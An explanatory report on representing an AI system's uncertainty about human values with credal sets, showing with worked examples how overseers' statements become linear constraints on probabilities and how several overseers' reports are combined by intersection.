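# Representing uncertainty about human values with sets of probability distributions

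## What does it mean to hold a set of probability distributions about human values?

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of uncertainty. Philosophers and statisticians developed the idea, which belongs to the field of imprecise probability, for cases where the evidence is too sparse or conflicting to support a single distribution. The idea also suits AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would want, because an AI system that acts for people seldom knows exactly what they value. It can ask them, however. The people whose judgements the system takes as evidence are called its overseers, and what each of them states is called a report. If each report rules out some distributions over the possible accounts of human values, the system can keep the distributions that every report allows and use the whole set to choose its actions.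 Most of the underlying theory concerns experts, bettors and statistical inference, so applying it to human values needs some care.

### Value hypotheses and expected values

A value hypothesis is one candidate account of what people value, written as a utility function: a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Suppose that exactly one of three value hypotheses is right. Under autonomy, what matters is that people run their own lives. Under welfare, it is that their lives go well, and under fairness, that benefits and burdens fall evenly. (This is a toy. Someone who thinks the truth is a blend of the three could add the blend as a fourth hypothesis.)

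The system has three actions open to it, with these utilities:

| Action | Autonomy | Welfare | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Act 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Ask again | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

For example, Act 1 could be carrying out a patient's wish to stop a treatment, and Act 2 could be continuing the treatment. Asking again gives a middling result whichever hypothesis is right.

A probability distribution over the hypotheses is a triple (a, w, f), where a is the probability that autonomy is right, w that welfare is, and f that fairness is. None of the numbers is negative and they add up to 1, so the triples fill a flat triangle. Its corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and at each corner one hypothesis is certain. A point's probability for a hypothesis is its distance from the side opposite that hypothesis's corner, divided by the triangle's height.

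The expected value of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

E(Act 1) = 10a + 0w + 4f

E(Act 2) = 2a + 10w + 5f

E(Ask again) = 5.2

The option with the highest expected value depends on which distribution the system uses. With equal probabilities of one third, Act 2 ranks highest, with an expected value of about 5.7 compared with about 4.7 for Act 1. With probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), Act 1 ranks highest at 5.8, Act 2 falls to 5.0, and asking again is between them.

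Adding utilities across hypotheses assumes that the hypotheses share a scale, so that 10 under autonomy is worth as much as 10 under welfare. Utility functions alone do not establish a shared scale. At equal probabilities, doubling every number in the autonomy column raises Act 1 to 8 but Act 2 to only about 6.3, even though each hypothesis still ranks the actions as before. The example stipulates a common scale, but a real system would need a way to obtain one, and a set of distributions does not provide it.

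### Credal sets, lower expectations and upper expectations

Suppose the system has learnt only that autonomy has a probability of at least 0.4. The distributions that satisfy a ≥ 0.4 form a smaller triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6), cut from the original by a line parallel to the side opposite the autonomy corner. The system can keep this whole set instead of picking one distribution from it.

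That region is a credal set in the strict sense, a closed and convex set of distributions. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, here the line a = 0.4. Convex means that if two distributions p and q belong to the set, so does every mixture λp + (1 − λ)q with λ between 0 and 1. These mixtures form the straight line segment between p and q. Quaeghebeur (2024), in *Introduction to imprecise probabilities*, uses the term more broadly for any non-empty set of distributions, and notes that non-strict bounds on probabilities or expectations, such as a ≥ 0.4, always produce closed, convex sets, whereas a hand-picked list of distributions generally does not.

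Each distribution in a credal set C gives an action its own expected value. The two ends of the resulting range have names:

lower expectation of an action = the minimum of E_p(action) over all p in C

upper expectation of an action = the maximum of E_p(action) over all p in C

For a ≥ 0.4, the set of distributions has corners at (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6). Act 1 has an expected value of 10 at the first corner, 10 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 4 at the second, and 10 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 6.4 at the third, so its lower expectation is 4 and its upper expectation is 10. The same calculations for Act 2 give 2, 6.8 and 3.8, so its expected value ranges from 2 to 6.8. Asking again has a lower and upper expectation of 5.2.

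Although the set holds infinitely many distributions, checking the three corners of the small triangle is enough to find an act's lowest and highest expected values, because expected value is linear in the probabilities. Every point of the triangle is a mixture of the corners, and the expected value at that point is the same mixture of the corner values. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is an equal mixture of the three corners, and Act 1's expected value there is 6 + 0.8 = 6.8, the average of 10, 4 and 6.4. A weighted average never falls below the smallest number that goes into it or rises above the largest, so no interior point can have a lower expected value than the lowest corner or a higher one than the highest. Geometrically, all the distributions that give Act 1 some fixed expected value lie on a straight line across the big triangle. If we slide that line towards lower values, the last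 part of the set it touches is a corner or an entire edge, whose end points are corners.

The shortcut of checking only the corners works for any credal set with finitely many corners. Quaeghebeur applies it to a set built by mixing distributions rather than by imposing a bound like a ≥ 0.4. Each distribution in the set gives two thirds of the weight to (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and one third to any distribution over the same three outcomes. Someone who only two-thirds trusted a survey might use such a set. Its corners are (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). For a payoff of (1, 0, −1), checking these three corners gives a lower expectation of −1/2, the same as minimising over every possible mixture.

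The smallest credal sets contain a single distribution, so the lower and upper expectations are equal and ordinary probability theory applies. The largest is the vacuous set, the full triangle, which Quaeghebeur describes as expressing "complete ignorance". Each of its three corners gives one possibility probability 1, so an action's lower expectation is its worst utility in the table and its upper expectation is its best. The lower and upper expectations are 0 and 10 for Act 1, 2 and 10 for Act 2, and both 5.2 for asking again.

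The vacuous set does not rank the two acts, because some distributions in it favour Act 1 and others favour Act 2. The equal distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) does not express the same ignorance, since it ranks Act 2 about one unit above Act 1, and knowing nothing does not justify that ranking.

The ranges leave out some of the information in the set. Suppose a variant of Act 1 is worth half a unit more than Act 1 under every hypothesis. It is then better by half a unit under every distribution in the set. But with a ≥ 0.4, its range is 4.5 to 10.5 and Act 1's is 4 to 10, so someone who saw only these overlapping ranges could not tell which action was better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes the same point with a coin of unknown bias. The probabilities of heads and tails each range from 0 to 1, but those two intervals don't show that the probabilities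 must add up to 1.

### Where the idea comes from

George Boole expressed doubts in 1854 about assigning a single number to every uncertain claim, and John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared. The philosopher Isaac Levi gave the approach of using sets of probability distributions much of its present form in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) and his book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) brought together the scattered mathematics and established the field's name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, regular conferences began in 1999 and a learned society followed in 2002.

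One reason to use a set of distributions instead of a single one is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone might assign heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin that nobody has ever tossed. Another reason comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example of an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. A set that allows black any probability from 0 to 2/3 is compatible with both choices, whether or not they are wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments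 in which such choices were rarer than people usually suppose.

Levi held in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) that someone who is thinking clearly may conclude from the available evidence that any exact probability would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

Levi also required the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. He thought that if a person is torn between p and q, each mixture of the two is a possible way to resolve the conflict, and somebody who is suspending judgement should not rule out possible resolutions in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes his case for these particular averages as underexplained. A known drawback is that a mixture can lose independence even when p and q agree on it. Suppose two events are independent under both, with a probability of 1/3 each under p and 2/3 each under q. An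 equal mixture gives each event a probability of 1/2, but gives both together 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. This does not affect lower and upper expectations because, by the corner argument, adding mixtures to a set never changes the minimum or maximum expectation.

This treatment of values differs from Levi's. He represented a person with unresolved values by a second convex set, made up of utility functions. Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* describes how the two sets combine, with beliefs about the world varying over one and values varying independently over the other. Levi's scheme doesn't assign probabilities to utility functions, but a system with value hypotheses does. It treats the question of which utility function is right as having an answer that evidence can bear on, which is what allows an overseer's statement about human values to constrain the probabilities.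 The drawback is that this presupposes a fact about what people value.

### A credal set is not a distribution over distributions

Levi's 1985 paper distinguishes two readings of a set of distributions. On the "black box" reading, a person has one exact distribution, or is at least committed to having one, and the set lists the candidates for it, so the vagueness lies in the measurement. Seidenfeld notes that rounding probabilities to five decimal places produces this harmless kind of vagueness. On the reading Levi prefers, the set is the person's whole state of uncertainty, with no hidden distribution behind it, and every member is a permissible basis for computing expected values. Levi calls the first case "imprecise" and the second "indeterminate", though the wider literature uses "imprecise" for both. This report uses "credal set about human values" in Levi's second sense.

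The black box reading invites an obvious next step. If one of these distributions is the real one and the system is unsure which, why not give each a probability as well? Statisticians do this routinely. But for comparing actions, the extra layer vanishes. Let μ(p) be the weight on distribution p, with finitely many distributions in play. The probability of a hypothesis X is then

p*(X) = the sum over all p of μ(p) × p(X)

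and p* is a single ordinary distribution. Put equal weights on the three corners of the a ≥ 0.4 set and the result is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The expected values are 6.8 for Act 1, 5.2 for asking again and 4.2 for Act 2, a complete ranking with no ranges left. Shift the weights to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, with the large share on (0.4, 0.6, 0), and p* becomes (0.46, 0.48, 0.06). Now Act 2 leads with about 6.0 and Act 1 comes last with about 4.8.

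Both sets of weights are consistent with everything the system had learnt, namely that a is at least 0.4. The ranking came from the weights, which the evidence did not determine. Somebody could devise another use for μ that does not average the distributions into one and that allows two actions to remain unranked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this might be a genuine rival to credal sets, but it would depart just as far from the orthodox theory. A credal set has no weights, so different distributions in it can favour different actions, and a system that holds one needs a further rule before it can act.

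## How does an overseer's report become a set of allowed distributions?

Overseers are more likely to say that autonomy probably matters, or that one act is better than another, than to state a credal set directly. The system has to turn each statement into a condition on the probabilities (a, w, f).

### Statements as linear constraints

In the running example, where a, w and f are the probabilities that autonomy, welfare and fairness are right, statements become constraints like this:

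| Statement | Constraint | Corners of the allowed set |
|---|---|---|
| "Autonomy has a probability of at least 0.4" | a ≥ 0.4 | (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0), (0.4, 0, 0.6) |
| "Act 2 is worth at least 5" | 2a + 10w + 5f ≥ 5 | (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.625, 0.375, 0) |
| "Act 1 is at least as good as Act 2" | 8a − 10w − f ≥ 0 | (1, 0, 0), (5/9, 4/9, 0), (1/9, 0, 8/9) |

The last constraint comes from subtracting one expected value from the other: (10a + 4f) − (2a + 10w + 5f) = 8a − 10w − f. All three constraints are linear in the probabilities, so each cuts the triangle along a straight line and keeps one side. De Cooman's (2022) lecture slides, *Imprecision (not as a problem, but as part of the solution)*, show such cuts made one after another, including the two cuts for the statement that one possibility is between one and three times as probable as another.

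Comparisons are attractive because they don't require the overseer to think in probabilities. The probability bounds come from the table of utilities. If all the remaining probability is on welfare, where Act 1 is ten units worse, the comparison requires autonomy to have a probability of at least 5/9. If the remaining probability is all on fairness, where Act 1 is only one unit worse, 1/9 is enough.

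Some statements don't fit this form. An overseer might say "I'm nearly sure it's autonomy or nearly sure it's welfare, but I can't tell you which", meaning a ≥ 0.9 or w ≥ 0.9. That allows two small triangles, one at the autonomy corner and one at the welfare corner. Making the set convex would add distributions such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), which the overseer ruled out.

### Lower expectations as buying prices

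*Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions* (Troffaes, 2006) sets out Peter Walley's behavioural interpretation of lower expectations for experts in general. Suppose the amount a reward pays depends on which possibility turns out to be true. A person's lower expectation for the reward is the highest price s such that they would buy it at any price below s. Their upper expectation is the lowest price at which they would sell it. The gap between the two measures how imprecise their judgement is.

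Every row of the table has the same form: the expected value of some reward is at least some price. An overseer who would pay up to 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if autonomy is right and nothing otherwise is committed to a ≥ 0.4. Giving up Act 2 for Act 1 gains 8 under autonomy but loses 10 under welfare and 1 under fairness, and an overseer who calls Act 1 at least as good is willing to make that swap at a price of 0. An upper bound such as a ≤ 0.7 also fits, since it is the same as a price of −0.7 for a ticket that costs its holder 1 if autonomy is right.

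Nobody has to place these bets. Their prices specify what someone commits to by making a statement, so we can test whether a report makes sense.

### Sure loss and natural extension

Suppose an overseer reports that autonomy has a probability of at least 0.6, and also that Act 2 is at least as good as Act 1. Neither statement is odd, and it isn't obvious that they clash. But by the first, the overseer would pay 0.6 for an autonomy ticket, and by the second they would swap Act 1 for Act 2 for free. If they buy eighteen tickets and make the swap once, their net gain is:

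autonomy right: 18 × 0.4 − 8 = −0.8

welfare right: 18 × (−0.6) + 10 = −0.8

fairness right: 18 × (−0.6) + 1 = −9.8

The overseer loses whichever hypothesis is right. This is a sure loss, and a report avoids it if no combination of purchases at the stated prices has this result. In terms of distributions, a report avoids sure loss exactly when at least one distribution satisfies all of its statements. Here none does, because the preference for Act 2 caps the probability of autonomy at 5/9, or about 0.56. (Several overseers who each avoid sure loss can still incur one jointly.)

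A report that avoids sure loss usually implies more than the overseer stated. Its natural extension assigns a lower expectation to every possible reward, as cautiously as the report allows. Troffaes defines it as the smallest assignment that meets four conditions: every reward's lower expectation is at least its worst payoff; multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies its lower expectation by the same number; the lower expectation of the sum of two rewards is at least the sum of their lower expectations; and every reward in the report has a lower expectation at least as high as the one reported.

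A linear program computes it. Take a consistent report, "autonomy has a probability of at least 0.4, and Act 1 is at least as good as Act 2". What is the highest price for Act 1 that this report supports? Call the price α, and let the overseer hold λ₁ autonomy tickets bought at 0.4 each and make λ₂ swaps of Act 2 for Act 1. Neither number can be negative, but both can be fractions. The program maximises α subject to

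10 − α ≥ 0.6λ₁ + 8λ₂ (autonomy)

0 − α ≥ −0.4λ₁ − 10λ₂ (welfare)

4 − α ≥ −0.4λ₁ − λ₂ (fairness)

The left side is the net gain from buying Act 1 at price α, and the right side is the net gain from deals the overseer already accepts. If buying Act 1 does at least as well as those deals under every hypothesis, the overseer has no reason to refuse it. The best solution is λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 4/9, which gives α ≈ 5.24.

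The geometric method from the previous section gives the same answer, as linear programming duality guarantees. The two constraints leave a four-sided region, and Act 1 has its lowest expected value at the corner (0.4, 0.289, 0.311), where it is 4 + 4 × 0.311 ≈ 5.24. With a ≥ 0.4 alone, Act 1's lower expectation was 4. Adding the comparison raises it to about 5.24, just above the 5.2 from asking again.

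Solving the same program also reveals whether a report contradicts itself. For the overseer who wanted a ≥ 0.6 and preferred Act 2, eighteen tickets and one swap make all three right-hand sides negative. Multiplying both numbers by any factor multiplies the right-hand sides by the same factor, so they can be made as negative as we like and α can rise without limit. Troffaes notes that if the answer is infinite for one reward, it is infinite for every reward, so solving the program once, for any act, is enough to detect the contradiction.

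A consistent report can still have the milder fault of understating the overseer's view. This would happen if the overseer with the consistent report added that Act 1 is worth at least 5, because their other statements already imply that it is worth at least 5.24. Troffaes calls a report coherent when its natural extension leaves every stated price unchanged, so the expanded report would be incoherent. This is harmless when building a credal set, because the weaker statement excludes no distribution that the others allow.

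### Comparing strengths of preference between moral theories

The theory so far is standard for experts on any subject. When the subject is human values, prices also depend on the common scale stipulated in the running example. Troffaes expresses payoffs in "some linear utility", which money approximates well enough for small bets about the weather. But a price of 4 for Act 1 has no clear meaning unless those 4 units are worth the same under every hypothesis.

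Research on moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral theory is correct) faces the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers training an AI agent on a weighted sum of what several theories recommend. But it notes that it is unclear how to put theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology (which judges acts by duties and prohibitions) on one scale, and suggests that they may be fundamentally incomparable.

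The same report from an overseer can produce very different constraints depending on how utilities are scaled. If every autonomy utility is multiplied by k, "Act 1 is at least as good as Act 2" becomes 8ka − 10w − f ≥ 0. When fairness has probability zero, this requires autonomy to have a probability of at least 10/(8k + 10), which is about 0.93 for k = 0.1, 0.56 for k = 1 and 0.11 for k = 10. Factors of this size aren't far-fetched. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) observe that an absolute prohibition on torture may count torture as an order of magnitude worse than consequentialism does, though they set aside the question of how to assign such values.

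Rescaling doesn't affect plain bounds on probabilities, like a ≥ 0.4, but it can change bounds on expected values and comparisons between acts. A system unsure about the scale could list autonomy several times, once for each candidate value of k. The constraints would stay linear, but somebody would still have to supply the candidates and say what unit they are all measured in.

Some theories don't supply strengths of preference. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) distinguishes theories whose scores can be compared with other theories' scores, theories whose scores can't, and theories that only rank the options. Theories of the last kind can't supply numbers like the 8 and the −10 in the constraint. The system could then read "Act 1 is at least as good" as "the hypotheses that favour Act 1 have a total probability of at least one half". In the example only autonomy favours Act 1, so this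 gives a ≥ 0.5, which is linear and needs no common scale. But a one-unit difference under fairness then counts as much as a ten-unit difference under welfare, which is not what an overseer who had the stakes in mind meant.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* follows William MacAskill's 2014 proposal to merge the comparable theories into one "virtual" theory by expected value, and then handle the incomparable ones separately. This would be awkward with a credal set, because the merged theory's utilities depend on the relative probabilities of the theories in it, so a set of distributions would produce a range of merged theories.

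An overseer's probabilities may also depend on the setting in which they gave them. Szabo and Modgil imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a scarce stock of insulin that dozens of diabetics may need. They argue that the robot should give its utilitarian evaluation less weight there, because it can't predict well whether the insulin will matter. One could reply that unreliable predictions are a reason to adjust the utilities, not the probabilities of the theories. But if overseers use their probabilities to express how much to rely on a theory in a given situation, the resulting constraint holds only for similar situations.

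### What the overseer believes about the acts

The comparison constraint is also right only if the overseer expects the same results from each act as the system does. Suppose the overseer mistakenly thinks that continuing the treatment works poorly, and would score Act 2 at 4 under welfare, where the table has 10. Their statement that Act 1 is at least as good then means that 8a − 4w − f ≥ 0. If the system uses its own table, it treats the overseer's mistake about medicine as a judgement about values, and excludes (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which the overseer's statement allows.

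Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study this problem for AI systems that learn from human feedback. One of their examples is an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball from their angle. A system with an accurate model of the viewers' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping.

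In their model, a person's feedback on an observation is a weighted sum of the degrees to which they believe certain features are present, with the weights set by their values. If the system knows how observations lead to beliefs, it can work out which sets of weights would have produced the feedback. Usually more than one would, so the result is a set of possible return functions, which score whole courses of behaviour. Feedback shrinks this set too, although it is not a credal set.

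In another example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code, whose quality depends on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, and the other three have none. The feedback therefore provides no information about how much vulnerabilities matter, so it is compatible with a return function that rewards them.

That happens when the system has the right model of the evaluator. Suppose instead that the system wrongly assumes the evaluator notices everything, and that the evaluator's true weights are −10 for vulnerabilities, −3 for syntax errors, 1 for simplicity and 5 for validity. The evaluator notices only that the flawed block is valid and rates it 5. From the other ratings, the system can work out that validity alone is worth 5, so it concludes that the vulnerability has a weight of exactly 0. The correct model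 would have given it a wide set that includes the true value, −10.

Lang and Forré also show that the model doesn't have to be exact. They say a model covers the true one if it can reproduce every pairing of values and feedback that the true one can. A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and if it leaves none, the system recovers the correct return function. The natural counterpart for credal sets would be to keep every distribution that some plausible account of the overseer's beliefs allows. If the overseer might put Act 2 anywhere from 4 to 10 under welfare, the system would use 8a − 4w − f ≥ 0, the weakest of the candidate constraints. It would lose some information, but it wouldn't rule out any distribution because of the overseer's medical mistake. It is harder to say where the plausible accounts would come from. Lang and Forré propose building covering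 models out of large pretrained AI models, but their paper is theoretical and they present this as a preliminary idea.

### Can overseers be rewarded for honest imprecise reports?

All of this assumes that overseers report what they believe. When a forecaster reports a single probability, a strictly proper scoring rule can encourage honesty. This is a reward or penalty that makes the truthful report the best one in expectation. Under the Brier score, for example, the penalty for a forecast of x is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x², which is smallest at x = 0.6.

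*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no scoring rule for sets of distributions makes the honest report do at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's set, and strictly better under at least one. Even without the "strictly better" condition, the only rules left give every report the same score.

The vacuous set, which represents a forecaster who knows nothing, helps explain why. It includes, for each outcome, a distribution that makes that outcome certain, so the vacuous report must score at least as well as every other report whatever happens. A forecaster with a narrower set must expect their own report to score at least as well as the vacuous one. Both requirements can hold only if the two reports score the same on every outcome that the forecaster thinks possible.

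Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, defends scoring rules for imprecise forecasts against earlier theorems of this kind. His rules take a weighted average of the penalties for the most accurate distribution in the set (weight α) and the least accurate one (weight 1 − α). (This α is unrelated to the price above.) A higher α puts more priority on avoiding error and less on pinning down the truth. With the Brier score and α = 0.7, the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.21 whether or not the event happens, and the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 gets 0.22. Someone whose honest answer is 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore get a lower penalty by reporting the wider interval.

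Konek accepts this. He holds that different values of α express different priorities, and that for every interval, some α rules out such guaranteed improvement. To elicit reports, he proposes tailoring the rule to the person, and he notes that ordinary scoring rules need tailoring too. For example, someone with £3 and logarithmic utility for money, whose probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, would report roughly 0.14, 0.24 and 0.62 under the Brier score. This is a fair point about scoring rules, but tailoring is of limited help here because the right α for an overseer depends on the interval that the system is trying to find out.

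Singh and colleagues get around their own impossibility result by involving the decision-maker who will use the forecast. The decision-maker tells the forecaster in advance that the corners of the reported set will be averaged using weights drawn at random after the report. The decision-maker then acts on the resulting distribution and pays the forecaster a share of the utility. Because any weighting might come up, misplacing a corner risks a worse decision and so a lower payment. They prove that this scheme is strictly proper, provided that every distribution has a single best act. With only three acts, that condition fails, because Act 1 and Act 2 tie along part of the line 8a = 10w + f. Also, wherever Act 1 is clearly best, a small misreport changes neither the decision nor the payment.

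All of these rules need an outcome, which is a bigger obstacle for human values. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes how the COVID-19 Forecast Hub scored intervals for case numbers, hospitalisations and deaths, penalising each interval for its width and for how far the true figure fell outside it. The true figures arrived within weeks, but it is unclear what observation would show that autonomy is right and welfare is wrong. A patient's recovery after continued treatment is compatible with both. Payment by a share of the utility has the same problem, since the system can't calculate the share without knowing which utility function to use.

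Judging overseers on their long-run record would still require outcomes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a series of interval forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that happened lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A forecaster who answers "between 0 and 1" every time always passes this test.

There are substitutes, though each changes what the system rewards. The system could score overseers on something it can observe, such as whether patients endorse the decision a year later, but it would then be eliciting forecasts of endorsement and would need a further assumption to get from endorsement to value. It could also pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), which covers opinions as well as measurements, calls such a mechanism truthful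 if honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, meaning that honesty is each person's best choice as long as the others are honest. This method doesn't require observing an outcome, but it wouldn't penalize a mistake that everybody shares.

Many overseers would presumably answer honestly without payment, but those who want a particular decision might not, and people who care about values usually care which act the system chooses. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, analyse reporters with a stake in the decision, although their reports are about uncertain future events, which eventually have outcomes. How far any scheme can limit manipulation depends on the size of those stakes, the budget for payments, the number of reporters, and how sharply the decision responds to their reports.

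## What does intersecting the reports do, and what does it assume?

Suppose several overseers have answered honestly and the system has turned each answer into a credal set. The conjunction rule combines these sets by intersection, so the system keeps a distribution only if it belongs to every set. An intersection of closed, convex sets is closed and convex, so the result is another credal set, unless the reports conflict and the intersection is empty.

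The rule comes from Peter Walley's work on expert opinion, first in *The elicitation and aggregation of beliefs* (1982) and then in his 1991 book. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling with imprecise probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend an argument that they trace to the 1982 work. The argument is that no method of merging several exact distributions into a single one meets every reasonable requirement, which is a reason to let the merged opinion be a set.

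### Trusting every overseer at once

Troffaes derives the conjunction rule from a definition of trust. One person trusts another if they are willing to buy every reward at any price the other would pay for it. This means the first person's lower expectation for every reward is at least as high as the other's.

For credal sets, this means the system trusts an overseer exactly when its own set lies inside the overseer's set. If it does, the system takes its minimum over a subset of the overseer's distributions, so that minimum can't be lower than the overseer's. Suppose instead that the system's set contains a distribution p that the overseer has ruled out. Because the overseer's set is closed and convex, a straight line across the triangle separates p from that set. The line corresponds to a reward whose expected value is lower under p than under any distribution in the overseer's set. The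 overseer would therefore pay some price for this reward that the system would not, so the system does not trust the overseer.

To trust several overseers at once, the system needs a set that lies inside all of theirs, and therefore inside the intersection. Many sets meet this condition, including any single distribution that every overseer allows. Troffaes picks the most cautious one, which has the lowest lower expectations. This is the largest such set, the whole intersection. Any smaller set would add opinions that the reports don't support. De Cooman and Troffaes (2004), in *Coherent lower previsions in systems modelling*, prove for experts in general that describing the rule by trust and describing it by intersection always give the same result.

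This requires a lot of trust in the overseer, because it covers everything the overseer said and other people's opinions can't offset any of it. Troffaes also has a more general model in which trust in each expert ranges from 0 to 1, and the conjunction rule is the special case where trust in every expert is 1. He suggests treating an expert who knows some subjects better than others as several "sub-experts", one for each subject, with a different degree of trust in each. A system that uses the plain conjunction rule could also separate subjects, for example by accepting a nurse's statements about what patients want and leaving out her statements about how a hospital should share its budget. But it would have to accept each statement completely or ignore it.

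### An example with three overseers

Suppose one overseer reports that autonomy has a probability of at least 0.4, another that welfare has at least 0.3, and a third that fairness has at least 0.2. These minimums add up to 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to distribute among the three values. The intersection of the reports is a small triangle with corners (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). At these corners, the remaining 0.1 goes entirely to autonomy, welfare and fairness, respectively.

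| Credal set | Share of the full triangle's area | Expected value of Act 1 | Expected value of Act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0.4 | 36% | 4 to 10 | 2 to 6.8 |
| w ≥ 0.3 | 49% | 0 to 7 | 4.4 to 10 |
| f ≥ 0.2 | 64% | 0.8 to 8.8 | 2.6 to 9 |
| All three | 1% | 4.8 to 5.8 | 5 to 5.8 |

Three rather vague statements together exclude 99% of the triangle. The system still can't rank the two acts, since Act 1 is 0.8 units better at the autonomy corner of the small triangle and 1 unit worse at the welfare corner. But the acts now differ by at most one unit, whereas with a ≥ 0.4 alone, Act 1 could have been as much as eight units better.

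The combined lower expectation of Act 1 is 4.8, which is more than any one of the three overseers would pay for it. Troffaes's linear program for the conjunction shows where the extra comes from. It is the same as the program for a single report, except that the system can combine deals from different people. To find the lower expectation of a reward X, the system looks for the highest α such that, under every hypothesis h,

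X(h) − α ≥ the sum over all overseers k and all their statements Y of λ(k, Y) × (Y(h) − P(k, Y))

Here P(k, Y) is the price that overseer k puts on the reward Y, and λ(k, Y) is how many of those rewards the system buys at that price, which can't be negative. For Act 1, let the system buy λ₁ autonomy tickets at 0.4, λ₂ welfare tickets at 0.3 and λ₃ fairness tickets at 0.2:

10 − α ≥ 0.6λ₁ − 0.3λ₂ − 0.2λ₃ (autonomy)

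0 − α ≥ −0.4λ₁ + 0.7λ₂ − 0.2λ₃ (welfare)

4 − α ≥ −0.4λ₁ − 0.3λ₂ + 0.8λ₃ (fairness)

The best solution is λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0 and λ₃ = 4. Like Act 1, ten autonomy tickets and four fairness tickets together pay 10 under autonomy, nothing under welfare and 4 under fairness. At the overseers' prices they cost 10 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 4.8. The overseer who spoke about autonomy would pay 4 for Act 1, because their report guarantees no value for fairness tickets. The overseer who spoke about fairness would pay 0.8, and a system that trusts both overseers would pay the sum of these amounts, 4.8.

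When the overseers have all put prices on the same rewards, de Cooman and Troffaes give a shortcut. The system takes the highest price that anyone offers for each reward and then computes the natural extension of those prices. The second step is necessary because the highest price that any of the three overseers would pay for Act 1 is 4, but the natural extension raises it to 4.8.

### Each added report can only narrow the set

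The system can combine the reports in any order and get the same result. De Cooman and Troffaes require this of any good rule, because the experts' opinions give no reason to combine some before others.

Repeating a report also changes nothing, because a set intersected with itself is the same set. If two overseers took their view of autonomy from the same article, the system doesn't count the article twice, even if it has no record that they both read it. The drawback is that ten people who independently concluded that a ≥ 0.4 narrow the set no more than one person does.

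An overseer with no opinion reports the vacuous set, which also leaves the intersection unchanged. People can therefore admit ignorance without weakening what others have reported.

Each additional report either narrows the set or leaves it unchanged. The appeal of this is easiest to see when overseers rule hypotheses out. If one is sure that the answer isn't fairness and another is sure that it isn't autonomy, the only distribution left is (0, 1, 0), so welfare is certain, which neither overseer knew alone. De Cooman and Troffaes prove that in cases like this the conjunction rule amounts to ordinary deduction, and Bradley (2019), in *Aggregating Belief Models*, studies the combination of opinions in a general framework that has propositional logic and imprecise probability as special cases. The deduction assumes that both overseers are right. If either is wrong, the answer isn't welfare,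 and the system is certain of something false.

Nau (1999) objects in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities* that an intersection is generally too tight because it reflects only the most extreme opinions. He expects a large pool of opinions to settle towards something like an average, and he points out that the rule cannot give better-informed people more weight.

The example supports his point. Suppose ninety-nine overseers each make one of the three statements above, and a hundredth says autonomy has a probability of at least 0.48. The intersection shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its area, with corners (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.48, 0.32, 0.2) and (0.48, 0.3, 0.22). Act 1 is now worth at least 5.6, while Act 2 is worth at most 5.16 and asking again is worth 5.2, so one overseer has settled a choice that the other ninety-nine left open. The intersection would be the same if everyone who spoke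 about autonomy had said at least 0.48, so the system can't determine from its credal set whether it is following a consensus or an outlier.

If the hundredth overseer had said 0.5, only one distribution would have remained, and any higher number would have left none. The system therefore looks most certain just before the reports contradict each other. A tiny intersection can mean that the overseers know a great deal, or that their reports are close to contradicting each other.

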